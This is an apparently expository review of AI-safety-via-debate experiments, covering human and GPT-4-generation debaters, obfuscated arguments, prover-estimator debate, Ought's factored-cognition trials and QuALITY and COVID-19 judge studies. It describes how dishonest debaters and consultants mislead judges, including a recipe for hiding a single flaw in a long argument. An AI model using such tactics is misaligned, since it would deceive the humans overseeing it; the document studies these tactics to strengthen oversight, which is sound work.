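The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require more understanding than calculation. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside the same weight of water that it turns into. The team had also tried questions about texts that only the debaters could read, but preferred physics because it involves concepts unfamiliar to the judge. They dropped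 a question about slinkies because nobody on the team could explain the answer shown in videos.

At first the team planned to measure the judges' accuracy statistically. Debaters would exchange statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk would judge the transcripts. The team would compare their verdicts with the answers people gave before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

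The team then decided instead to aim for rules under which judges would pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and participants would feel that lying put a debater at a fundamental disadvantage. Showing statistically that a new rule had helped could have taken hundreds of judgements, whereas a few bad debates were enough to show that the rules fell short of the target. This let the team change the rules quickly, but meant they never measured how well the judges did. Neither this post nor its sequel gives the share of debates that judges decided correctly.

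Barnes and Christiano published the sequel, *Debate update*, in December 2020. By then the team was recruiting judges through another crowdsourcing service, Positly, and again found many of them inattentive or poor at reasoning. It started accepting only people who correctly answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition kept out people who might already know the answers.

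### How the rules changed

Liars did well in the early free-text debates because they could dodge questions. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The liar pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

The team responded by making debaters commit to specific claims. Each debater now set out an argument of two to four short claims, with a limit of 250 characters, and the opponent objected to particular ones. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. The next round dealt with a single challenged objection, and the debaters kept narrowing the dispute until the judge could decide it. Whoever won the last round won the debate. As a precaution, the team let the liar choose which objection to pursue.

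Short claims are often ambiguous. One liar argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it includes the air, the displacement doesn't change. The liar could switch between the two meanings depending on which half of the argument was challenged.

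To prevent this, the team introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment they made a claim, before they knew which part of it would matter. Suppose the liar says there are five prime numbers up to 10, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. The honest debater asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it does, the liar has counted 5 twice. If not, the second count is wrong, because 7 is the only prime in the range. This procedure differs from the one of the same name that Brown-Cohen and colleagues later analysed.

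Developers can save a copy of an AI system at any moment. Since people can't be copied, the debaters could instead go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent, or call in a teammate who had read only the earlier part.

Honest debaters must also be able to admit uncertainty. If the honest debater says a claim is 98% likely and the liar says 99.99%, the liar looks better whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. The team therefore replaced winning and losing with a score for the accuracy of the probabilities. With a logarithmic score, the honest debater loses ln(0.9999 ÷ 0.98), or 0.02, relative to the liar when the claim is true and gains ln(0.02 ÷ 0.0001), or 5.3, when it is false, for an average gain of about 0.09 per claim.

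### Obfuscated arguments

None of these rules solved a problem that Barnes ran into while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She believed that without friction they had to squirt equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The liar could nevertheless argue as follows:

1. By Bernoulli's principle, the pressure is lower where water flows faster.
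2. The principle applies when no energy is lost, as in this question.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.
4. According to the principle, the pressure is higher in one pipe than in the other.
5. So the water from that pipe squirts farther.

Barnes, the honest debater, was fairly sure the conclusion was false but couldn't say which step was wrong. Under the rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. The perpetual motion argument might have convinced a judge who compared the two cases as a whole, but the team wanted judges to decide one narrow claim, because they thought this was more likely to work on subjects the judge doesn't understand.

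The third step is probably the weak one. Without friction, water under higher pressure also moves more slowly, and the two effects cancel by the time the water leaves the pipe. If the debaters had known more physics, one could have pointed this out, but the other could also have made the argument longer.

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a general recipe for such arguments, and as far as they could tell it worked on every physics question they were studying. The liar picks a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the liar's answer is wrong. The liar then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. The flaw is in the implication if the claim is true and in the claim itself if it is false, but neither debater knows which part is flawed. The liar can split both parts again in the same way.

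In a version of the recipe that uses formal logic, each split doubles the number of steps, but only one step is false. After ten splits there are 1,024 steps. An honest debater who has to guess at each split which half contains the flaw has a (½)¹⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of finding it. In the other 99.9% of debates, the judge checks a true step.

Honest arguments can look much like obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments about physics, and each had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. A dishonest debater can respond that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, which is what an honest debater says about an obfuscated one. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, two debaters who disagree about whether it contains a flaw, and a step that turns out to be correct.

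Even a perfect judge would not solve this problem, because the judge in the example makes no mistake and the weakness lies in the structure of debate. The problem does not arise in the mathematical case for debate, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who would always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with limited debaters, one can essentially trust only conclusions that a debater has the computing power to verify.

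Debate is also harder because experts often know an answer from experience but can't turn that knowledge into steps a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano found that the judge of an honest argument would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a final step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask. An AI system that has learned from patterns in data may have the same difficulty explaining its answers.

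The evidence for this consists of examples the researchers built themselves. A reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, and the answer was "Not systematically". The examples show that the team could construct such arguments, but not how often an expert new to the arguments would find the flaws.

### Prover-estimator debate

The honest debater in the pipe example knew something useful, namely that the argument contained a mistake, but the rules gave her no way to use it. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol that does:

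1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each subclaim is.
3. Alice picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits it further.
4. If Bob's new estimates contradict his earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points and he loses them. If they contradict it in the other direction, she loses points.
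5. At the end, a human judge decides the last claim, and the rules compare Bob's estimate with the verdict.

Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob can tell which it is. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats the trick, he is off by at most one point in the next round. Alice earns very little because she can't find the flaw either.

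If Alice is honest and Bob lies about her main claim, he must either keep lying until the judge's verdict exposes him or start telling the truth and contradict himself. The points at stake grow each round, so Alice gains more by catching him than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

This works only if small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion, a condition called stability. Suppose the conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true, all ten are true, and Bob understates the probability of each by one percentage point. The implied probability that all ten are true can then be as much as ten points too low, so Bob can mislead on the conclusion while being nearly right about every subclaim.

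If any six of the ten subclaims are enough, the conclusion fails only when at least five are false. With a 1% chance of error on each, the average number of false subclaims is 0.1, and the chance of five or more is at most 0.1 ÷ 5, or 2%. The first argument multiplies Bob's errors by ten and the second by two. This factor applies again in each round and determines how many debates a developer needs before training gives a useful signal. Over four rounds, the developer needs on the order of 10⁴, or 10,000, debates for the first kind of argument and 2⁴, or 16, for the second.

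The protocol protects the judge from obfuscated arguments partly by failing to reward honest ones that are just as fragile. When Alice's honest argument is unstable, she may be unable to earn a reward for it, but she still can't profit from lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore consider the protocol safe to use even if stability is in doubt. It will still leave some questions unanswered when both debaters know the answer. The clearest example is a question whose answer depends on a mathematical proof that needs every one of its steps, and they suggest that debaters write such proofs in a form that a computer can check.

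Their 2025 version also included a proof that an argument can be made stable if enough independent pieces of evidence support it. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines what happens when the evidence only seems independent. If eleven independent pieces are each wrong 10% of the time, a majority of them is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. If all eleven rely on the same faulty source, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Checking pieces individually would not reveal the difference, because each has a 10% error rate in both cases. Even with a correlation of 0.01, any amount of evidence provides no more information than 100 independent pieces. The same arithmetic limits how much can be learned from repeated verdicts by one judge.

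Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already said that the judge could not verify independence within the protocol. In a July 2026 revision, they dropped this proof, acknowledged an error in the earlier version of their main theorem, and changed the definition of stability. The new definition allows Bob's errors to coincide in the worst possible way, as the six-out-of-ten calculation does. The definition does not establish which real questions have stable arguments.

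The proof shows that Bob has a good strategy, but its method for constructing that strategy requires the true answers, so nobody can use it. *When Debate Fails* tested whether ordinary training would find a good strategy, using a model with a billion parameters, questions about long passages and stronger AI models as the judge. Training failed to find one, perhaps partly because the model was small, though the paper also attributes the failure to a mismatch between the incentives and the training method.

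### Ought's experiments with partial views

A flaw can stay hidden in debate because the judge examines only one path through the argument. The research organisation Ought tried having people check every step. It studied factored cognition, the idea that a group can solve or check a problem too large for any one member, with each person seeing only a small part. Debate and iterated amplification both depend on breaking up problems this way.

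Ought first had participants break up tasks, then in 2019 switched to breaking up the evaluation of an expert's work. By that October, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week. Ought (2020) reported an experiment with film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals.

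Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged every step. The combined verdict accepted a claim only if every step passed, so one weak link was enough to reject it. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements:

| What the judges saw | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
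|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| One step each of an argument with subclaims and quotations | 69% | 42% | 91% |

Rejecting every claim would have been correct about 51% of the time. The best result is also biased upward, because Ought chose how to combine the judgements after seeing the data, separately for each row. Three other ways of combining them for the longest arguments were correct 67%, 59% and 55% of the time. Ought did not think the results showed whether adding subclaims had helped.

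Judges disagreed widely about the same step, which matters when every step has to pass. If an argument has four sound steps and each independently passes 80% of the time, the whole argument passes only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). This is close to the 42% of true claims the judges accepted. Checking every step removes the need to find the flawed one, but it gives judges more chances to reject a good argument by mistake.

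The judges also accepted some false claims. One was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations that called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college, but that was clear only from remarks scattered through the review, and the second expert could reply only with a short quotation. Under one way of combining the judgements, nine false claims passed. In eight of these, the judges had overlooked missing evidence, which a quotation cannot show. Here the judges missed the flaw because each had too little context and the second expert wasn't allowed to explain, not because it was hidden in a huge argument.

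### The end of the human-only experiments

Both groups moved on to other work. Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions could not be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate to check. In those cases, people would have to trust what a model had learned from data. Barnes and Christiano expected to learn more about that from machine-learning experiments or theory than from further experiments on people.

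Ought's method needed many judgements. Its longest arguments had about four steps and took about 32 judgements each. Ought hoped to reach trees five levels deep, which would need around 150 steps and over 1,100 judgements per claim if they branched at the same rate. Language models could supply these judgements far more cheaply, and in 2019 Ought was already testing whether models could break up questions. Accuracy was 30% on one set of complex questions. Ought's founders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, later argued for AI systems whose individual steps people can supervise. They built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise scientific papers.

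The change of direction left the original question unsettled. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, had posted the results on LessWrong, where a reader later asked what had happened to the work and what that implied for this approach to AI safety. Forty-nine short arguments about film reviews, written by Ought's own staff, are too few and too simple to show that factored cognition fails.

The OpenAI team learned more from its debates about the rules than about the judges. It needed only a small group of people and a book of puzzles to find ways to cheat that the mathematical theory had ruled out by assumption. But it had set aside most of Irving and Askell's questions about judges. It screened people for critical reasoning without reporting whether those who passed judged debates any better, and it didn't test whether training helped.

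Obfuscation also does not rule out debate entirely. In the discussion under *Debate update*, a reader suggested having both debaters write out their whole argument beforehand, so that the honest one could quote the unsupported passage. The reply was that this works when the argument is short enough to write down, and that debates in practice would be run in a similar way. It was still unknown how accurately people judge debates of that length.

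## Human judges who cannot see the evidence

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers at New York University, Anthropic and University College London measured how often people reach the right verdict about a text they have read little or none of. Samuel Bowman, who worked at both New York University and Anthropic, co-wrote all five of the main studies. In the two earliest, hearing arguments from both sides did not make judges more accurate. In the two latest, judges of debates were correct about ten percentage points more often than judges who questioned a single consultant.

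### A story the judge has not read

All five studies took questions from QuALITY, a collection that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) introduced to test whether language models can understand long documents. People read a whole text, typically a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words, and wrote multiple-choice questions about it. Other people then answered the questions, some with unlimited time and some with only 45 seconds to look at the text. Unhurried readers were right 93.5% of the time, while hurried readers answered only about half of the questions correctly. The later debate studies kept only hard questions, which unhurried readers got right and most hurried readers got wrong.

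The task meets several of Irving and Askell's criteria. The experimenter knows the answer, the debaters can know more than the judge, and the story is too long to quote in full. A genuine quotation is also a fact the judge can rely on, like the revealed pixel in OpenAI's image game. The debate studies offered judges two answers, the right one and a wrong one that readers had found tempting, so a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

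In one story, an alien ship carries off a group of humans, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both advocates quoted the passage in which the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters will be displeased. The dishonest advocate argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The honest one pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that, so a judge who can't search the story has to decide whom to believe.

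### Two studies in which arguments did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest form of debate, in which each side makes one statement and nobody replies. They hired 14 experienced writers, who read stories and argued for assigned answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus for each judge they persuaded, five times as large if the answer was false.

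The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. They had 90 seconds with the story, under one of three conditions. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, about half of the total, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and both sides' quotations, and 71.7% with the story, quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions, so the quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

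Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. They had learned that half of the arguments they read defended a false answer, as would also be true in a real debate. But these judges were no more or less accurate than those who reported reading the arguments.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that judges needed to see rebuttals, since neither writer had seen the other's argument. In the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), new writers wrote a reply to each of the original arguments. The researchers also chose better judges, keeping the 16 most accurate of the 32 freelancers they tried out, and gave them five minutes per judgement instead of 90 seconds.

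Judges who had only the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. Judges who also read the arguments and replies were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. The rest abstained. The small difference in errors disappeared when the researchers changed the bonuses to reward abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

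Poorly written arguments don't easily explain the result. When members of the team rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning they could think of nothing better, both sides averaged above 7. But the raters noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, which may make this kind of task especially hard for debate.

### Sandwiching and the unreliable assistant

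A month after the two-turn study, Bowman and colleagues tried a different kind of help. Their experiment used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task that a model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts mark the results at the end.

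Cotra gives the example of people with no medical training trying to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. The model has read far more medical research than any one doctor, along with a lot of nonsense. The untrained people would be in the same position as everyone would be with an AI system more capable than any expert, except that a doctor can check afterwards whether they succeeded.

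Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key instead of experts. For the QuALITY questions, participants had five minutes and saw all four answer options, so guessing would give 25%. Only the model, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, had access to the story. The people were right 48.6% of the time alone, the model 59.2%, and the two together 76.8%. A second group answered exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers many academic and professional subjects. The people and the model each scored 57.2% alone, and together they scored 75.4%.

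Participants found ways to use an assistant they couldn't trust. Several asked it for a quotation that contained the answer, then looked up the passage. Others rephrased a question or restarted the conversation to check whether the assistant's answers were consistent.

This is a much larger gain than in any of the debate studies, but the model was trying to be helpful. It made mistakes, but nobody had assigned it a false answer to defend. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which people supervising a superhuman system could not do. Only five people did each task, and the researchers dropped the best of each five for doing too well alone to count as a non-expert. One of the two people dropped had scored 89% on the stories without any help. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that removing such people makes it harder to observe cases where the assistant doesn't help.

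### Competitive debaters and a judge who asks questions

Michael and colleagues returned to debate in 2023 and changed several things at once. The judge could no longer open the story and saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Software highlighted genuine quotations so that debaters could not pass off invented ones. The judge could question the debaters after every round and chose when to stop. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve came from the university's debating team, and six were members of the research team.

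Each debater had 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. Judges stated a probability for each answer and scored log₂ p, where p is the probability they had given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. After two extra rounds, a judge who ends on 90% for one answer scores −0.25 if that answer is right and −3.42 if it is wrong. A judge who says 50% at the outset scores −1.

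Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Judges in consultancies would have scored better by always declaring themselves undecided, because they were too confident when they were wrong, even though they picked the right answer fairly often.

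Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Their simplest trick, when asked for contrary evidence, was to say that the story contained none. Judges learned to ask for the lines before and after a quotation, or for passages from parts of the story that the consultant had avoided. Even so, in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent produces that evidence.

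The researchers also had GPT-4 play the experts. Judges were then right about equally often in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%). GPT-4 was bad at both debating and consulting. More than a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, and its dishonest arguments were so clumsy that judges were right more often with dishonest GPT-4 consultants (87%) than with honest ones (74%).

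### Debates between language models

By early 2024, better models and better prompting had made AI debaters usable. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. In every round, each debater wrote 16 versions of its argument. Another copy of the model, which had not read the story, then picked the version it estimated would most persuade a judge for use in the debate. Each transcript had three rounds and at most 900 words, whether from two debaters or one consultant.

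The researchers recruited 30 people, trained them and kept 21, who made 953 judgements about 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. Given only the question and the two answers, they were right 60% of the time, though on a different set of questions. GPT-4-Turbo, judging without the story, was right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time in the same three conditions. People were better judges than the best model available in every condition. In debates, people tended to be underconfident, while the model was overconfident.

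The human judges could also tell roughly when their verdicts were likely to be right. Judges who read fixed debate transcripts were at least 75% sure of their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

Khan and colleagues then used model judges to test the effect of more persuasive debaters, in a tournament among 20 debaters made from four models with different amounts of selection. Debaters that were more persuasive overall had a larger advantage when they argued for the true answer, and judges were more accurate when these debaters faced copies of themselves. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because selection improved the case for false answers more than the case for true ones. The designers of debate had hoped for this pattern. However, the debaters had not been trained to debate, and their earlier training had encouraged honesty. On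 other question sets, models arguing for a false answer often conceded, which is one reason the researchers chose QuALITY.

### Why the results turned positive

| Study | Judges | Access to the story | Comparison | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single turn | 194 | 90 seconds | Quotations alone, then with arguments | 73.3% → 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 | 5 minutes | Quotations alone, then with arguments and replies | 74.8% → 72.2% |
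| Bowman and colleagues | 4 | 5 minutes | Alone, then with a chat assistant | 48.6% → 76.8% |
| Michael and colleagues | Up to 19 | Quotations only | Consultancy, then debate | 74% → 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Quotations only | Consultancy, then debate | 78% → 88% |

The judge's questions are the easiest explanation to rule out. Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy whether judges took part in the debate or only read the finished transcript, although Michael and colleagues thought that questioning had probably helped and had found debates without it confusing in their pilots. Debate length doesn't seem to matter much either. Model judges in Khan and colleagues' study did best after one or two rounds, and those in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) were as accurate after one turn as after two.

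Debater skill probably made some difference. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%, so debate beat consultancy only with the more skilled speakers. When Khan and colleagues gave their human judges debates between two weaker models, accuracy fell. Both teams also read the debates that judges got wrong and found that the most common cause of error was an honest debater overlooking good evidence. More skilled debaters would presumably do this less often, but those arguing for the wrong answer might also find lies that these judges never encountered.

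Verified quotations are essential to the later results. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a liar could make up a different story in which the false answer is true. When they removed the quotations and left only the arguments, model judges became less accurate. But quotations can't explain why the later experiments found a clear benefit and Parrish's found none, because Parrish's judges had genuine quotations too.

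The later studies differ from Parrish's mainly in what they compared. Parrish's judges had both sides' quotations in every condition that mattered, so those experiments tested whether arguments added anything to the quotations. In the later studies, judges saw a quotation only if someone chose to show it, and the experiments tested whether a second speaker added anything to the first. Arguments may add little to a balanced set of quotations while an opponent adds a great deal to a one-sided set, so the later studies don't overturn the earlier ones.

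### Is debate only a way of passing on hidden text?

A sceptic could say that these judges learned the answer by reading short quotations from the story, and that the debate itself mattered little. *L-Eval* (2023), a test of how language models handle long documents, reports that most QuALITY questions can be solved by extracting paragraphs from the text, which lends this some support. Of the judges Khan and colleagues surveyed, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

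The best evidence for the objection is an experiment by Khan and colleagues with model judges. The judges were more accurate when debaters could only quote the story than when they could also argue. Free argument evidently helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. The researchers kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read. No study has repeated the quotation-only test with human judges who can't see the story, although it is the obvious next step after Parrish's results.

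Showing judges more of the text does not by itself make them more accurate, however. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story and debaters 3.5%, yet the consultants' judges did worse. A dishonest consultant can fill the quota with misleading passages. Debate seems to add someone who has a reason to find the passage that the other side left out.

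Helping judges who cannot see the evidence is useful, but Irving and Askell wanted debate to do more. An AI system may know something because it reasons better than people or has absorbed patterns from millions of examples, and then there may be no decisive sentence to quote. In preliminary tests by Khan and colleagues, model judges who had the same information as the debaters mostly gained nothing from debate. The experiments with hidden evidence also did not demand much reasoning from the judge. Michael and colleagues found no serious problems with obfuscated arguments, which is unsurprising when a few lines of a short story can settle the question.

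### How much of the gain comes from the low bar

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* uses a model as the judge and tests three versions of consultancy, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of baseline. In one version, double consultancy, the judge reads one consultant for each answer, but the consultants never respond to each other.

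| Judge's accuracy | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and combined | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Two consultants, read together | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beats a single consultant by 9 points on both easier and harder questions. Hearing a consultant for each side provides 8.7 of those points on the easier questions and 5.3 on the harder ones. So most of the benefit comes from hearing both sides, and rebuttal adds a noticeable amount only when the question is hard. The human studies can't separate the two effects, because neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues had people read two independent consultants.

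Debate does pass the other test, which compares judges who see a debate with unaided judges. People answered correctly 88% of the time with debates and 60% of the time with no transcript. But almost any genuine information helps a judge who knows nothing, and even consultants who lied half the time raised accuracy to 78%.

### A few judges, many judgements

Michael and colleagues' result is statistically fragile. They report p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. By Hickey and colleagues' sample-size formula, a study needs about 260 sessions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 74% to 84%, but Michael and colleagues had only 154 and 96.

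Debates between people began in February 2023, but consultancies did not begin until June, after some participants had left and others had joined. By then the judges had months of practice with debates and were new to consultancies, which may have made consultancy look worse than it is.

Khan and colleagues avoided most of these problems. Each of the 21 judges made about 45 judgements, spread roughly evenly over the conditions, and each question came up about equally often in every condition. An unusually good judge or an easy question would therefore raise the scores in every condition. The advantage of debate was clear when judges read fixed transcripts (p = 0.001) and marginal when they took part (p = 0.048). The second team found the same ten-point difference with new judges and AI debaters, which is better evidence than either p-value. The evidence still comes from a small, selected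 group reading one kind of fiction.

All of the AI debaters belong to the GPT-4 generation or earlier, and newer work suggests that the lying side was weak at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI systems are more persuasive than even coached champion debaters. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still reports a benefit from debate.

### The seven questions of 2019

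| Question from Irving and Askell | What the five studies did |
|---|---|
| 1. How good are people by default? | Partly answered: ordinary crowdworkers gained nothing from single arguments |
| 2. Can researchers pick out good judges? | Every team selected its judges, but none tested the selection |
| 3. Does skill carry over to other subjects? | Never tried |
| 4. Does training help? | Judges practised, but no study compared them with untrained judges |
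| 5. Which questions do people answer best? | Informal impressions only |
| 6. Which limits on debaters help? | Tests of quotations, length and number of rounds, but not of tone |
| 7. How should judges work together? | Votes only, with no discussion |

The studies made the most progress on the last question, how to combine judgments. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, pooling the verdicts of four assisted participants, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 76.8% to 86.0%. In the debates of Khan and colleagues, the same kind of vote raised it from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Six independent judges who are each right 88% of the time would reach 98.6% by majority vote. With only 47 questions, each worth about two percentage points, the difference is too small to show whether the judges shared errors. None of the studies let judges discuss a case, review one another's reasoning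 or use a structured procedure such as Delphi.

Khan and colleagues came closest to selecting judges without an answer key, as Irving and Askell had asked. They chose judges by how often each person agreed with the others and how well each explained their verdicts, but they don't report how the nine rejected people would have done. Michael and colleagues mention two judges who were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. If they judged 18 each, someone whose true accuracy is 84% would have about a 4% chance of getting all 18 right, so among as many as 19 judges, one or two could do it by luck.

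Practice had little visible effect on how well judges used arguments. Parrish's crowdworkers improved by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, but they improved just as much when they had no arguments to read, so they were probably getting better at searching the stories. No study included argument mapping or training against specific biases.

To trust judges on questions without known answers, we most need to know whether their skill carries over from one subject to another, and these studies could not have detected that. Bowman and colleagues used two subjects but gave them to different people, and the other studies used only stories. Using fiction also kept the judges' own opinions from influencing their answers. In 91% of the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, the judge began within five percentage points of even odds, so nobody learned how well judges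 do when they start out convinced of the wrong answer.

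## Human judges with prior beliefs and biases

Irving and Askell worried in 2019 that debate might reinforce a judge's biases instead of correcting them. More recent studies test this by recruiting judges who hold views on the subject or have reason to trust the AI system, and one gave debaters rhetorical tricks to use on the judges.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims were true or false, first alone and then after a three-round debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The judges could ask questions in both formats, and the models could cite reference sources.

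The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers. People can't judge most of them from their general outlook on the pandemic. Someone who believes that masks work may still not know whether home-made cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones.

| Judges' accuracy, before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
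| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were 10 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics, but consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that debate helps mainstream judges most, although the gap comes from the effects of consultancy. The sceptics' 4.7-point advantage could also be due to chance (p = 0.2), as could the difference between the groups (p = 0.13).

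Mainstream judges did badly in consultancies because they gave up correct answers. When they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they kept their answer in only 30 of 76 sessions, while sceptics kept theirs in 39 of 64. People who trust official science may be quicker to defer to an adviser who cites studies, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

The same pattern shows what debate did for these judges. Of the mainstream judges who started out right, debate misled about 13% and consultancy about 36%. Of those who started out wrong, debate corrected about 43% and consultancy about 42%. Debate protected correct judges much better than a consultant did, but it was no better at changing the minds of mistaken ones. The results for all judges, grouped by how confident they were at the start, are similar:

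| Confidence at the start | Correct judges misled: debate | Consultancy | Mistaken judges corrected: debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 11.8% | 40.7% | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| 40–70% | 20.2% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Above 70% | 13.1% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

The differences in misled judges, but not in corrected judges, are statistically significant at every level of confidence; those in corrected judges are significant at none. The bottom row, which comes closest to the concern raised in 2019, shows that two thirds of the judges who had been confident and wrong were still wrong after a debate.

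Debate also improved the judges' estimates of how likely they were to be right. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they stated and the actual outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Lower scores are better, and the consultancy judges would have scored 0.25 if they had always answered "50%". Judges were overconfident in both conditions, most of all when they said they were more than 80% sure.

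The experiment is a weaker test of prior belief than it seems, because the two groups started with almost the same accuracy. If sceptical views had strongly distorted judgements of these claims, sceptics should have started with much lower accuracy. The sample is also a problem, because the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. There were 448 sessions of each kind, but participants averaged 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, which implies that about 68 people judged consultancies and only about 51 judged debates.

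In the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change and reported gains over consultancy of 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The COVID-19 result is at the top of that range.

They also replaced the human judges with copies of GPT-4o, each told to judge as a person with one participant's age, politics and pandemic beliefs. These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when the debaters didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges.

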